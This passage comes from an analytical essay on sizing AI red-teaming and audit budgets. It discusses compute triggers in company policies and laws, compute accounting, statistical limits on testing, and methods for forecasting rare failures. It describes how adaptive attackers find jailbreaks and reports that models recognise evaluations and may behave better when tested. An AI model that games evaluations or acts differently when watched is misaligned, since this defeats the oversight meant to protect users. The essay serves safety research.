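Illinois's SB 315 goes further on audits by requiring large frontier developers to undergo an independent one every year from 2028. The frequency doesn't depend on training compute, so a company that quadruples its compute twice in a year faces one audit, as does a company that trains nothing larger. This makes some sense, since much of an audit concerns the company's procedures rather than its models. But an annual requirement does not by itself determine whether the auditors spend three weeks or most of the year on the job. Voluntary policies contain similar commitments. Anthropic has committed to a roughly annual outside review of whether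 it followed its main procedures, and METR's template includes a yearly compliance audit.

| Policy or law | Role of training compute | When testing, reporting or audits happen | How much testing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Fourfold trigger | At the trigger and every 3 months | Improvements costing up to 1% of training; dozens of expert hours per topic for the next risk class |
| Anthropic, 2024 revision | Fourfold trigger | At the trigger or after 6 months of improvements | Enough to match likely attackers |
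| Anthropic, July 2026 | No trigger | Reports every 3–6 months, and for significantly more capable models | "Significant effort" |
| OpenAI, 2023 | Twofold trigger | As often as needed | Worst known case, no set amount |
| OpenAI, 2025 | No trigger | Deployments that might reach a new danger threshold | Automated tests and expert "deep dives" |
| Google DeepMind, version 3.0 | No trigger | First release, then after material gains | No amount in the timing rule |
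| Naver | Indicator for a sixfold trigger | Quarterly, or sooner at the trigger | No amount in the timing rule |
| EU AI Act and Code | Coverage above 10^25 FLOP; optional trigger for lighter tests | Before release; reports at least every 6 months for the most capable models | State-of-the-art methods, adequate resources |
| California, SB 53 | Coverage above 10^26 | New or substantially modified models | Left to the developer's framework |
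| New York, RAISE Act | Coverage above 10^26 | No compute-based interval | Left to the developer's framework |
| Illinois, SB 315 | No effect on audit frequency | Yearly audit from 2028 | Not set by the yearly interval |

### Whether a trigger controls effort

If effective compute grows by a factor G, and each increase by a factor f triggers a round of tests, the number of rounds is

log G / log f, rounded down.

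A hundredfold increase therefore triggers six rounds of testing if the threshold is a twofold increase, three if it is fourfold and two if it is sixfold. If every round is the same size, total testing grows only with the logarithm of compute. After three fourfold increases, the model has 64 times the effective compute. If that growth came entirely from more training compute, each round of tests would be a sixty-fourth of its original size relative to training compute.

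To keep that share constant, each round would have to be four times as large as the last, but none of the triggers required this. Anthropic's 1% clause came closest, because testers had to consider more expensive improvements as training became more expensive. Together with the trigger, the clause could have made testing both regular and proportional, but Anthropic removed it after a year.

A compute trigger doesn't always determine how often a company tests, either. A footnote in Anthropic's 2026 policy gives an example in which compute and algorithmic efficiency each triple in a year, so effective compute grows ninefold. If that growth is steady, a fourfold increase takes about seven and a half months. The three-month limit of 2023 and the six-month limit of 2024 would both have come first, so the time limits would have determined when testing happened. The compute trigger would matter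 mainly when effective compute grew suddenly, such as when a company trains a much larger model within a few months.

Testing more often can also make each round shallower. A team with a fixed number of hours per year has half as many for each round if it tests every three months instead of every six. Anthropic described roughly this problem when it lengthened the interval between rounds. It had missed its deadline by three days, which it spent on better tests. A stricter trigger without a larger team could leave a developer knowing less about its models.

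A round of testing can also be very small. In 2023, Anthropic allowed testing in stages, so a model that scored low on a simple multiple-choice test might not need the more thorough evaluation. This is sensible if the simple test is reliable, but risky if it misses something. Two models that set off the same trigger could therefore receive very different amounts of testing, and the developer would have complied in both cases.

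A testing requirement triggered by growth in training compute still prevents a developer from scaling up a hundredfold without any testing, which is roughly what Anthropic designed it for. The companies' newer clauses on how deep testing should go mostly refer to attackers rather than to compute. Microsoft, in its framework as quoted by METR, asks testers to extrapolate to the resources of people who might misuse the model.

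Anthropic has also set a goal that measures red-teaming by its results. Once its models can fully automate AI research or dramatically accelerate it, the company plans for its internal red-teamers to be better at finding jailbreaks than all the participants in its bug bounty programmes combined. These programmes pay outsiders for reporting flaws. The goal doesn't specify hours or FLOP, so a team could meet it with better methods instead of a larger budget. Anthropic would still need a fair way to compare the two groups, because outsiders who find few jailbreaks may have had too little time or reward to look for them.

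## Why training compute is a hard base for a ratio

A rule that reserves 1% of training compute for testing doesn't set a budget until someone decides what training compute includes. The narrowest definition includes only the final training run, which produces the released model. The widest also includes small-scale experiments, failed runs, generating training data with other models, and training models that are never released. At OpenAI, the wide figure was about ten times the narrow one.

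### What 1% would buy

The best public estimates come from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared OpenAI with Z.ai and MiniMax, two smaller Chinese developers that disclosed their research and development (R&D) spending when they went public in January 2026. The last two columns below apply a 1% testing share to Denain and Wu's figures.

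| Company | R&D compute spending in a year | Share spent on final runs | 1% of R&D compute | 1% of final runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | $5 billion | 9.6% | $50 million | $4.8 million |
| Z.ai | $216 million | 12.3% | $2.2 million | $0.27 million |
| MiniMax | $141 million | 22.6% | $1.4 million | $0.32 million |

Brundage and colleagues estimated that even their lowest level of audit costs $300,000 to $600,000. If the ratio were applied only to spending on final training runs, Z.ai's budget for a year of models would not pay for one such audit. MiniMax would also owe more than Z.ai, although it spends about a third less on R&D compute, because a larger share of its spending goes to final runs.

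For the two Chinese companies, Denain and Wu took total spending from the listing documents and estimated the cost of the final runs with a formula:

cost = FLOP / (peak FLOP per second × utilisation × 3,600) × price per GPU-hour

They assumed utilisation of 15% to 35% for most training and a price of $1.50 to $3 per GPU-hour, then repeated the calculation 50,000 times with random values to see how much the answer varied. They also matched each year of spending with the models released in the year starting one quarter later, since companies pay for the work before the release.

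The results are rough. MiniMax's share depends heavily on one video model, Hailuo 02, which may have cost from $5 million to $51 million to train. Without the Hailuo family, the estimate falls to 12.2%, with a 90% interval of 6.4% to 23.5%. For reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its own attempts at problems, the post puts utilisation at 5% to 20% in the main text but 1% to 10% in the appendix.

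OpenAI's $5 billion is an estimate. Epoch AI built it from press reports of documents that OpenAI showed investors in September 2024, before the year was over. The documents listed $3 billion for training and $1 billion for research, with the research cost spread over "multiple years". Epoch AI assumed two years and doubled the research figure. For GPT-4.5, the largest run, it assumed 40,000 to 100,000 chips working for 90 to 165 days. Using the low values for chips, days and price gives about $130 million, and using the high values gives nearly $1.2 billion. Even the high figure is less than a quarter of $5 billion, so the finding that final runs take a minority of the spending looks more reliable than the 9.6% figure.

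These shares are also measured in dollars, while most rules are based on the number of operations. Experiments tend to use chips less fully than final runs do, so final runs probably account for a higher share of operations than of spending.

The compute used for a model's final training run can fall while the developer's R&D compute spending rises. Epoch AI estimates that GPT-5's final run used less compute than GPT-4.5's, while OpenAI's R&D compute spending rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. Tying the testing budget to a fixed share of the final run would have cut it for the newer and more capable model, while tying it to a fixed share of R&D compute spending would have raised the company's overall testing budget by about 80%.

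### What goes into the count

*Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* proposes that developers count all the compute they use to develop a model, whether or not the final model needed it. The paper is about legal thresholds, but leaving out compute does more harm when testing budgets are set as a ratio of it. A developer that leaves out half of a 10^26 FLOP run is still well above a threshold of 10^25, but if its testing budget must be 1% of training compute, the omission cuts that budget in half.

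The simplest way to understate training compute is to leave out failed and discarded runs. A developer that trains five versions of equal size and counts only the one it keeps shrinks the base by 80%. The paper criticises the Frontier Model Forum for recommending in 2024 that developers leave out discarded branches. One reason to count the discarded versions is that the developer got a better model by comparing all five, though the Forum's position has some merit, since a version that nobody uses needs no red-teaming.

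Generating synthetic data, meaning training text that another model writes, can take a sizeable part of the compute budget. In a post written with Google DeepMind policy staff, Epoch AI estimates that it took about 25% of the pretraining compute for Microsoft's phi-4, which it calls an extreme case. The EU counts this compute, but the Biden administration's executive order on AI did not, so the same model would have had a smaller base in the United States. A developer can also pay people to write the data, which costs money but uses almost no compute. For this reason, *Practical Principles* recommends separate thresholds for cost and compute. A testing rule could similarly require a share of cost or a share of compute, whichever is larger.

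In distillation, a small "student" model learns to imitate a larger "teacher". Epoch AI gives the example of DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the teacher's training compute. If only the student's training counted, its testing budget would be 97% smaller than the teacher's, even though it can do nearly as much. If the teacher's training also counts and the teacher has ten students, adding its full compute to each student's total counts the same operations ten times, while dividing it among them requires a formula that nobody has agreed on.

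The main example of distillation in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* is DeepSeek-V3, whose developer reported direct costs of less than $6 million. That figure left out the cost of the teacher model, DeepSeek-R1, and the paper concludes that the real cost was much greater. But the teacher may explain little of the gap, because R1 is itself built on V3, and Epoch AI estimates that the reinforcement learning added about $1 million. If DeepSeek resembled the three companies above, experiments and discarded runs would explain far more of it.

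Compute used for reinforcement learning is hard to count because much of it looks like ordinary use of a model. The developer runs the model to produce attempts at problems, and often trains separate reward models to score them, which Epoch AI says existing compute rules miss. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026), which proposes public accounts of how companies use their chips, puts these attempts under "internal inference", together with evaluations and coding agents. A developer could use such a broad category to move training compute out of the base or present it as testing.

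*Practical Principles* also lets developers exclude the compute used to make open models and datasets that they obtain free from others, because the amount may be unknown. Developers would still count anything they had openly released themselves within, for example, the previous six months. This is meant to stop a developer from publishing a half-finished model and restarting its count from zero, but a developer could still do so by waiting until the six months had passed.

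The other exemption covers work done only to reduce risks to society, such as filtering illegal images out of the training data. It makes sense for a threshold, because counting safety work could discourage it by pushing a model over the threshold. It is harder to justify for a ratio, because under a 1% rule another dollar of safety work would add one cent to the testing budget, which would hardly discourage anyone. The exemption also gives developers a reason to relabel ordinary research as safety. The paper's remedy is an itemised report that an auditor can check.

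### How compute and capability came apart

Even a perfect count of training compute would be a poor guide to how much there is to test. When legislators drafted the EU AI Act, pretraining, in which a model learns to predict text, made up 90% to 99% of training compute, according to Epoch AI. More compute then meant a larger model and more data, and fairly reliably a more capable model. OpenAI's o1 weakened that link in 2024. It was probably GPT-4o with added reasoning training, which is mostly reinforcement learning on difficult problems. This probably took less than 10% of the original pretraining compute. The score on a set of graduate-level science questions rose from 48% to 77%, partly because o1 spends longer on each answer. On that compute estimate, a testing budget set at a fixed share of training compute would have grown by less than 10%.

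Reasoning training then grew much faster than training as a whole. OpenAI used ten times as much of it for o3 as for o1, released four months earlier, while total training compute was growing about fourfold a year. Epoch AI pointed out in 2025 that this pace could last only until reasoning training was a large part of the total. At that point the total would be a somewhat better guide again, although a FLOP of reasoning training would still not be equivalent to a FLOP of pretraining.

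The amount of reinforcement learning also varies widely between models. It was about 20% of pretraining compute for DeepSeek-R1 but less than 1% for Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, which had comparable benchmark scores. Nvidia had first trained its model on reasoning examples generated by R1, so some of the compute behind the model's abilities counts toward DeepSeek's total rather than Nvidia's.

Better algorithms widen the gap further. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, used 1,324 benchmark results to place 179 models on a single scale of capability. They then related a model's capability C to its training compute F:

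C = k log F + b

Here k is how much capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and b stands for the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because the models within each generation differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among the most capable models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given level of capability fell each year by a factor of

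exp(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

At that rate, a level of capability that takes 10^26 FLOP today will take about 2.8×10^24 in two years. A testing budget set at 1% of training compute would shrink 36-fold for a model at that level, although the model would be just as useful to an attacker. The number of test runs would fall less, because smaller models use less compute per run. If the developer cut parameters and training tokens by the same factor, testers could do a sixth as many runs.

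The factor of six is very uncertain. Estimates from the three Llama generations range from 1 to 50, and the formula assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale. But if the factor is clearly above 1, a fixed share of training compute provides less and less testing for the same capability.

Anthropic gave more direct evidence on 4 December 2026, when its chief science officer published the company's training record. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that most Claude models released in 2026, including some that set new records, took less than 10^26 FLOP to train. In *backslashN's Shortform*, backslashN (2026) passed on a clarification that this figure includes reinforcement learning. A commenter there noted that the largest models could have used more, since the claim covers only "most" models.

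Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said outsiders generally overestimate the compute behind Claude, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). One commenter had guessed about 3×10^26 FLOP for one line of Claude models, then reworked the estimate assuming a quarter of that. If the lower figure is right, an outsider using the old estimate to check whether testing compute equaled 1% of training compute would have calculated only 0.25%, even if the true share was 1%. Anthropic has proposed lowering the legal threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP, which would bring more models under the law but would not make a ratio easier to check.

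The company also thinks that a developer might stay at the frontier without exceeding 10^26 FLOP in a single run, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese account of the post. A budget fixed as a share of the largest run's compute would then stop growing while the models kept improving. Compute would still matter a great deal for experiments, synthetic data and reinforcement learning, but much of it would be used outside the run that the rule measures.

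More pretraining doesn't necessarily mean more misbehaviour. Anthropic ran an automated alignment audit on four recent models, where lower scores are better. The smallest, Haiku 5.5, scored 3.19 and the largest, Fable 5.2, scored 2.67, with the other two between them in order of size. Fable 5.2 was also the most likely to notice that it was being tested, so it may have behaved better for that reason. If the pattern is real, a proportional budget gives the most testing to the models that fail least often. That makes sense only if their rarer failures are harder to find or do more damage.

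### Other possible bases

Effective compute accounts for better algorithms, so efficient training doesn't exempt a model from testing, but nobody can measure effective compute well. The European Commission tolerates a 30% error in estimates of raw training compute, whereas Ho and colleagues' estimates imply that one year's algorithmic progress could multiply effective compute by anything from 1 to 50.

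In 2023, Anthropic planned to track effective compute by pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts unseen text. But *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) points out that this loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost identical losses but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal capability index. Judged by loss alone, effective compute had not grown, so no new testing was due.

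Cotra and Denain (2026) found in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that OpenAI's loss had been falling about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 to 2025, but its models' capability scores did not rise correspondingly faster. Loss is also easy to manipulate. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) give the example of a model that never produces the letter Z, which would have infinite loss but could be extremely capable.

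A capability index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, measures the finished model and therefore includes the gains from reinforcement learning. A developer that understated its score would also make its product look worse to customers. But an index has no natural zero, so a percentage of it has no meaning. On the scale of Ho and colleagues, GPT-4 scores 1.60 and GPT-5 scores 2.65, so a budget proportional to the score would be 66% larger for GPT-5. Adding 10 to every model's score and every benchmark's difficulty would fit the data equally well, but the budget would then be only 9% larger. Differences between scores would stay the same, so an index could be used for a growth trigger, with a new round of tests after every rise of, for instance, 0.3.

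Research spending includes the experiments, teacher models and failed runs that a narrow count of training compute omits, so a developer cannot reduce its required testing budget by moving work from one stage to another. But research spending is a total for the whole company, so two models released in the same year would share one testing budget, and a developer could spend nearly all of it on the model that is easier to test.

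Someone would also have to separate research from a company's other compute spending. In *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, Josh You puts Anthropic's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion for the third quarter of 2026, but that includes the cost of serving customers. Dean and Larsen would have companies log the GPU-hours of every workload, classify them and let an outside auditor check the result. They concede that research that improves capabilities has no precise definition, and that their basic method would not withstand determined cheating. They think stronger auditing could keep the error around 6% even if companies tried to cheat, which would be less than the error the Commission tolerates for a single training run. Companies may do some of this voluntarily. Anthropic included compute allocation among the three measures it published in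 *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, and it plans to let outside evaluators verify them.

Deployment volume, such as the number of tokens a model produces for customers, tracks how many people a failure could reach, and developers already measure it for billing. Expected use also affects how rare a failure must be before testers can ignore it. But deployment volume is zero before release, when most testing happens, and stays at zero for a model that customers never use. In November 2026, Anthropic had deployed its strongest model only internally.

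### The case for compute as an early estimate

Training compute has the advantage of being known early enough to plan a red-teaming and audit budget. Developers decide roughly how much to use before training begins, and auditors can check the amount afterwards. It is also comparable across companies, as Epoch AI notes, though the comparison is only as reliable as the accounting. Nobody can score a model on an index before the model exists, and a developer that waits for the score may find the experts it needs already booked.

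A model's final training compute is less certain than the planned amount, because training continues after the first release. When Epoch AI estimated the compute used for OpenAI's updates to GPT-4o, it allowed for a range of 1% to 100% of the original model's training compute.

Epoch AI suggests using compute to identify the models that deserve scrutiny, and combining it with benchmarks and expert testing. A developer could budget in a similar way, reserving testers and chips according to the planned compute and revising the amount once the first capability results come in. For a model like GPT-5, which had a smaller final training run than its predecessor but greater abilities, the developer would have to increase the amount. This is harder than reducing it, since a tester booked for two weeks may not be free for six.

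## Statistical arguments about how much testing is enough

A developer can calculate how many tests it needs to show that a failure is rare. The number depends on how much people will use the model and how many failures they can tolerate. The calculation doesn't include training compute, though training compute does affect what each test costs.

### Clean tests and daily use

Suppose testers send a model n requests, picked at random from the kinds of requests that users will send, and see no failures. If the model fails at a rate p and the tests are independent, the chance of this result is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper limit on the failure rate is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

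(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, if an event never occurs in n independent tests, its true rate is below 3/n with about 95% confidence. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, a review of drug-safety methods, describes the rule's use for side effects not seen in a trial. If none of 3,000 patients had a particular reaction, the true rate is probably below one in 1,000. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

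A failure rate of one in a million sounds low, but a model that answers a billion requests a day would then fail 1,000 times a day. To show that it fails at most once a day, testers need three billion clean tests. In general,

n = 3V/H

where V is the number of requests per day and H is the number of failures per day that the developer will tolerate. A small model and a large one with the same traffic and the same tolerance need the same number of tests. If a large model serves only a few hundred researchers inside the company, it needs far fewer, unless its failures would be so much worse that H has to fall too.

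Three billion tests are three days' worth of traffic. If the developer could tolerate only one failure a year, it would need three years' worth. The approach is therefore practical for common, mild failures and close to useless for catastrophes. The answers also need grading. If an automated judge wrongly flags one answer in 10,000, three billion tests produce 300,000 false alarms, and people would have to check them all before reporting that the tests found no failures.

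OpenAI does a smaller version of this, which Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They take real conversations with an earlier model, have the new model write the next reply, and use a third model to grade the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After OpenAI released GPT-5.4, they searched a sample of about 700,000 items of real traffic for new kinds of misalignment. They found none, which suggests any new kind occurs less than about 0.003% of the time.

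The rule of three would give a limit of about 0.0004% for a sample that large. Williams and colleagues were more cautious because they assumed their search might miss anything that appeared fewer than ten times, and they allowed for up to ten new kinds of failure at once. At a billion requests a day, their limit of 0.003% would still allow roughly 30,000 failures daily. They acknowledge that a simulation of one million conversations would probably miss a catastrophic failure that happens once in 10 million. The chance of seeing it at least once is just under 10%.

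All these calculations assume that the tests resemble real use. The forecasts in the OpenAI study were generally within a factor of two to five of the rates after release, but GPT-5.4 used its browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, 21 times as often as predicted. That error came mostly from differences between the test setup and the live service. A limit based on clean tests could be wrong by a similar factor, and running more of the same tests would not correct it.

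Models can also recognise when they are being tested. When Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to classify transcripts, it labelled at least 98.9% of those from traditional evaluations as tests, but only 5.4% of those from real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to the rate for real ones. If a model behaves better when it recognises a test, even billions of clean results from traditional evaluations would be weak evidence about its behaviour with users.

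Outside auditors usually don't have access to a developer's traffic, so Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44, which seems a modest loss of accuracy for not relying on the developer's data. They tested this only for chat, where old conversations are probably a better guide than they would be for agents.

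### The limits that software engineers found

Engineers met this problem long ago with software for aircraft and industrial plants. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, the NASA researchers Butler and Finelli considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Such a system runs for 10^10 hours on average before it fails, so testers would wait about 1.14 million years to see one failure with a single copy, or 114 years with 10,000 copies running at once.

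They found an exception for systems that receive inputs rarely but that testers can run quickly. If a system gets one input a month in real use and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected testing time falls to 16 days. The exception didn't cover flight controls, which receive at least ten inputs a second. Language models are somewhat closer to it, because a developer can run thousands of copies at once, whereas testing flight software that way would require building thousands of aircraft computers. Running copies in parallel shortens the testing but doesn't reduce the number of tests, so the main obstacle becomes cost rather than time.

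Littlewood and Strigini (1993) asked in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems* what a failure-free test implies about the future. For an observer with no prior opinion about the software, they calculated the chance that it will run for a further time t after running without failure for a time t0:

t0 / (t0 + t)

The software therefore has only even odds of running without failure for as long again as it already has. The same calculation works with requests in place of hours. After three billion clean requests, the chance of handling the next day's billion without a failure is 75%. Raising that chance to 95% would take 19 billion clean requests in total. A developer that reported only the rule-of-three limit would make the same evidence sound stronger.

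A good reason to trust the software beforehand would reduce the testing needed, but Littlewood and Strigini show how strong that reason has to be. In their example, testers who run the software for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably last a million only if they essentially believed it already. A record of success with earlier products helps only a little. If a development method has met the standard n times out of n, the chance that it will do so again is (n + 1)/(n + 2), again starting from ignorance. After five successful models, that is 86%. This figure also depends on the next model being similar to the last five, which is doubtful if the developer trained it with far more compute or by a new method.

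Finding and fixing failures also brings diminishing returns. Littlewood and Strigini give figures for a command and control system that engineers tested and repaired. Between the 40th and 130th failures, total testing time grew almost twelvefold, but the estimated time to the next failure grew only 3.6-fold. Frequent faults tend to appear first, so later testing finds rarer ones, and fixing them improves reliability less.

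A fix can also create a new fault, and the only way they saw to rule this out was to run the repaired program for a long time. This is a problem for language models because developers often fix a failure with more training, which can change answers to unrelated requests. After such a fix, the developer can't simply add the tests the model passed before it to those it passed afterwards.

Another way to avoid billions of tests is to combine several safeguards and multiply their failure rates. Butler and Finelli describe three versions of a program that vote on each answer. If each version fails once in a million runs, and they fail independently, two or more will fail together about three times in a trillion. But programmers tend to make mistakes on the same difficult inputs. In an experiment they cite, researchers ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs and found many more shared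 failures than would occur if the versions failed independently. A developer that multiplied the miss rate of a model's refusals by that of a separate filter would also be assuming independence, and an unusual request might well get past both.

Testing can still usefully measure more modest levels of reliability. Ashmore, a British defence researcher, argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (2014) that engineers can quantify software reliability in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in all. Testers can reasonably establish that a chatbot gives bad medical advice less than once in 10,000 conversations, but they cannot use the same approach to establish that a model will almost never help to cause a disaster.

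### What the tests cost

Training compute matters once the developer has to pay for the tests. For a dense model, training compute C is about 6ND. If the developer increases parameters (N) and training tokens (D) in proportion, so that D = kN, then

C = 6kN², or N = √(C/6k)

Running the model takes about 2N operations per token. If each test uses T tokens, n tests take

2nTN = 2nT × √(C/6k)

The compute needed to run a fixed set of tests therefore grows with the square root of training compute. The table shows this for three billion tests of 1,000 tokens each, starting with the 500-billion-parameter model from the earlier example.

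| | First model | 100 times the training compute |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute (FLOP) | 10^26 | 10^28 |
| Parameters | 500 billion | 5 trillion |
| Compute for three billion tests (FLOP) | 3×10^24 | 3×10^25 |
| Share of training compute | 3% | 0.3% |
| Tests that a 3% share buys | 3 billion | 30 billion |

When training compute grows 100-fold, the same tests take ten times as much compute to run. A developer that keeps testing at 3% of training compute is therefore running ten times as many tests. That may be sensible, but it needs a reason other than the extra compute required to run the larger model.

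More users could be such a reason. If traffic also grows tenfold and the developer still tolerates only one failure a day, it needs ten times as many tests, each costing ten times as much. The total then grows 100-fold, as training compute does, so a fixed share gives the right budget. That share is ten times too high if traffic stays the same and ten times too low if traffic grows 100-fold.

The square-root scaling depends on how the developer spends the extra training compute. If all of it goes into training a model of the same size on more tokens, each test takes as much compute as before. If all of it goes into adding parameters, the compute needed for each test grows in proportion to training compute.

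Sparse models use only some of their parameters for each token, so the relevant N is the number of active parameters. The compute needed for each test still grows as the square root of training compute if active parameters and training tokens grow together. But a developer can add parameters while using few more of them per token, and spend the extra compute on more data. Test compute then grows much more slowly.

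Long reasoning has the opposite effect, because it increases T. If a model has ten times as many parameters and writes ten times as many tokens per answer, each test takes 100 times as much compute. If the model's training compute is also 100 times larger, a fixed share of it covers the same number of tests as before.

Heavy reinforcement learning adds training compute without adding parameters, so it doesn't by itself change the compute needed for each test. But it can teach a model to reason for longer, as it did with o1, and each test then takes more compute. The overall exponent could be above or below one half, and a developer would have to measure it for its own models. It applies only to asking a fixed set of questions. Researchers have separately measured how the compute needed to make a model robust grows with the model's size.

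### Estimating rare failures from fewer tests

Testers can estimate a small probability without waiting for the failure to occur by chance. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) do this in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* by altering a model's internal activations to create an unsafe version that gives harmful answers more often. They collect answers from the unsafe version and weight each harmful one by

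probability under the original model / probability under the unsafe version

The average of these weights, counting every harmless answer as zero, estimates how often the original model would give a harmful answer. The method needs 10 to 20 times fewer samples than simply repeating the request, and 500 samples can be enough to estimate a probability of around one in 10,000. But it estimates the risk for one request at a time, so testers still have to choose the requests. They also need access to the model's internals, which outside auditors often lack.

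In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) estimate the probability of rare model behaviors using only ordinary access. They approach a rare event through a series of less rare ones. For example, they could find the prompts that produce the longest tenth of answers, then explore similar prompts to find the longest tenth of those answers, and so on. Six steps reach an event with a probability of one in a million. Some estimates needed as few as 200 tests. But they studied only excessively long and repetitive answers, using artificial prompts, and they caution that the probabilities do not show how often these failures happen in real use.

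A third approach is to extrapolate from a small test set, as Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of them at Anthropic, do in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*. For each request in the set, they measure the elicitation probability, the chance that the model's answer shows the bad behaviour. A request that the model has refused every time so far may still have a chance of one in a million. The method uses the highest of these probabilities to predict the maximum among many more requests.

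They convert each elicitation probability p into a score, ψ = −log(−log p). For the riskiest requests, extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maximums, suggests a straight-line relationship:

log(1/n) = aψ + b

Here 1/n is the fraction of requests that score at least ψ. Jones and colleagues fit a and b to the ten highest scores and extend the line. Suppose the riskiest request in 100 has an elicitation probability of 10^−6 and the riskiest in 1,000 has one of 10^−4. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and on a straight line it shrinks by another third each time the number of requests grows tenfold. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the riskiest in 100,000 about 1.7%.

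To test the method on misuse, the researchers had a version of Claude without refusal training write 100,000 requests on each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological topics. They then used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The target models were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and the base versions of both. In most of these experiments, they measured the probability of one specific harmful sentence, which is quick to compute but misses other ways of giving the same information.

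Across these settings, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. For forecasts from 900 requests to 90,000, the figure was 86%. The average error was still 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, compared with 2.4 orders of magnitude for a simpler method that fits a curve to all the requests instead of just the riskiest. The simpler method underestimated the risk 72% of the time, compared with 34% for the paper's method. This matters because an underestimate could lead a developer to release a model too early.

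The forecasts also worked for ordinary use. Jones and colleagues instructed Claude 3.5 Sonnet to take on different roles, such as health assistant, and asked it multiple-choice questions about seeking power or avoiding shutdown. The forecast probabilities were off by 0.05 on average, compared with 0.12 for the simpler method. They acknowledge that a model's answers to multiple-choice questions may not match what it does when it can act.

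They also used the forecasts to decide how to spend a fixed red-teaming budget. A red-teamer could have either Claude 3.5 Haiku or the more capable Claude 3.5 Sonnet write the attacks. Sonnet's requests were better on average, but in the experiment each cost 10 to 100 times as much. After a trial of 100 to 1,000 requests from each model, they used the method to predict which one would find the more effective attack if it received the whole budget.

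It chose correctly in 63% of 223 settings, compared with 54% for always choosing the more frequent winner. When the two results differed by more than a factor of 100, it was right 79% of the time. In one case it correctly favoured Haiku, because ten times as many of its cheaper attempts outweighed Sonnet's higher quality. The improvement is modest, but two red-teaming budgets of equal size can evidently produce very different results depending on the attacker used.

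Jones and colleagues tested forecasts over at most three orders of magnitude, but extrapolating from 1,000 requests to the billion a model might receive in a day would span six. They expect the straight line to continue. Butler and Finelli warned against this kind of extrapolation, because a statistical model that fits at moderate failure rates may be wrong at very low ones, and nobody can run enough tests to find out. A forecast is still more informative than finding no failures in 1,000 requests, which is compatible with three million failures a day.

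*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) proposes making the forecasts more accurate by using more precise estimates of individual probabilities as inputs. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (2026) instead trains AI agents so that a small set of tasks gives a better forecast of their worst case in a larger set. Both methods could reduce the number of tests a developer needs, whatever the model's training compute.

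### Attackers who adapt

The rule of three gives an upper bound on the failure rate for the mix of requests tested, but attackers choose their own mix. Suppose a jailbreak works only if the attacker gets 40 yes-or-no choices about its wording right. A random request has about a one-in-a-trillion chance of matching all 40, so a billion random tests would almost certainly find nothing. But if the model's answers reveal whether each change helped, an attacker can work out the choices one at a time, in about 40 attempts. The attacker can then reuse the jailbreak or publish it, and the failure rate for requests that use it may be close to 100%.

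Real models don't give such clean feedback, but Angell and colleagues found that rewording a request, even without trying to attack the model, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The forecasts of Jones and colleagues don't solve this problem either, because they wrote all their misuse requests in advance, so no attacker learned from a refusal. They note that real adversaries may adjust to the model.

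Red-teamers can adapt as attackers do, but then they can't estimate a failure rate. Eshra and colleagues point out that a search that concentrates on successful prompts shows where a model fails but not how likely those failures are in any fixed mix of requests. Jones and colleagues add that such a search can find failures too rare to matter in practice, and can miss real ones by looking in the wrong place. If a red team spends 1,000 hours and finds nothing, it can't use 1,000 as the sample size in the rule of three, because the hours were neither random nor independent.

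For deliberate misuse, the budget therefore depends on how much effort attackers will make and how quickly that effort succeeds, which researchers have to measure by experiment. Traffic is a poor guide to the budget because a model with few users may still attract a determined attacker, who needs only one working jailbreak.

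## Experiments on what it costs to make larger models robust

To see how size affects the work of breaking or repairing a model, researchers run the same attacks on several models from one family. Models in a family differ in size but have similar, though rarely identical, training recipes. The largest models in the experiments below have 72 billion parameters, and many experiments use far smaller ones. Larger models were harder to break in some experiments but not in others.

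### Human red-teamers in 2022

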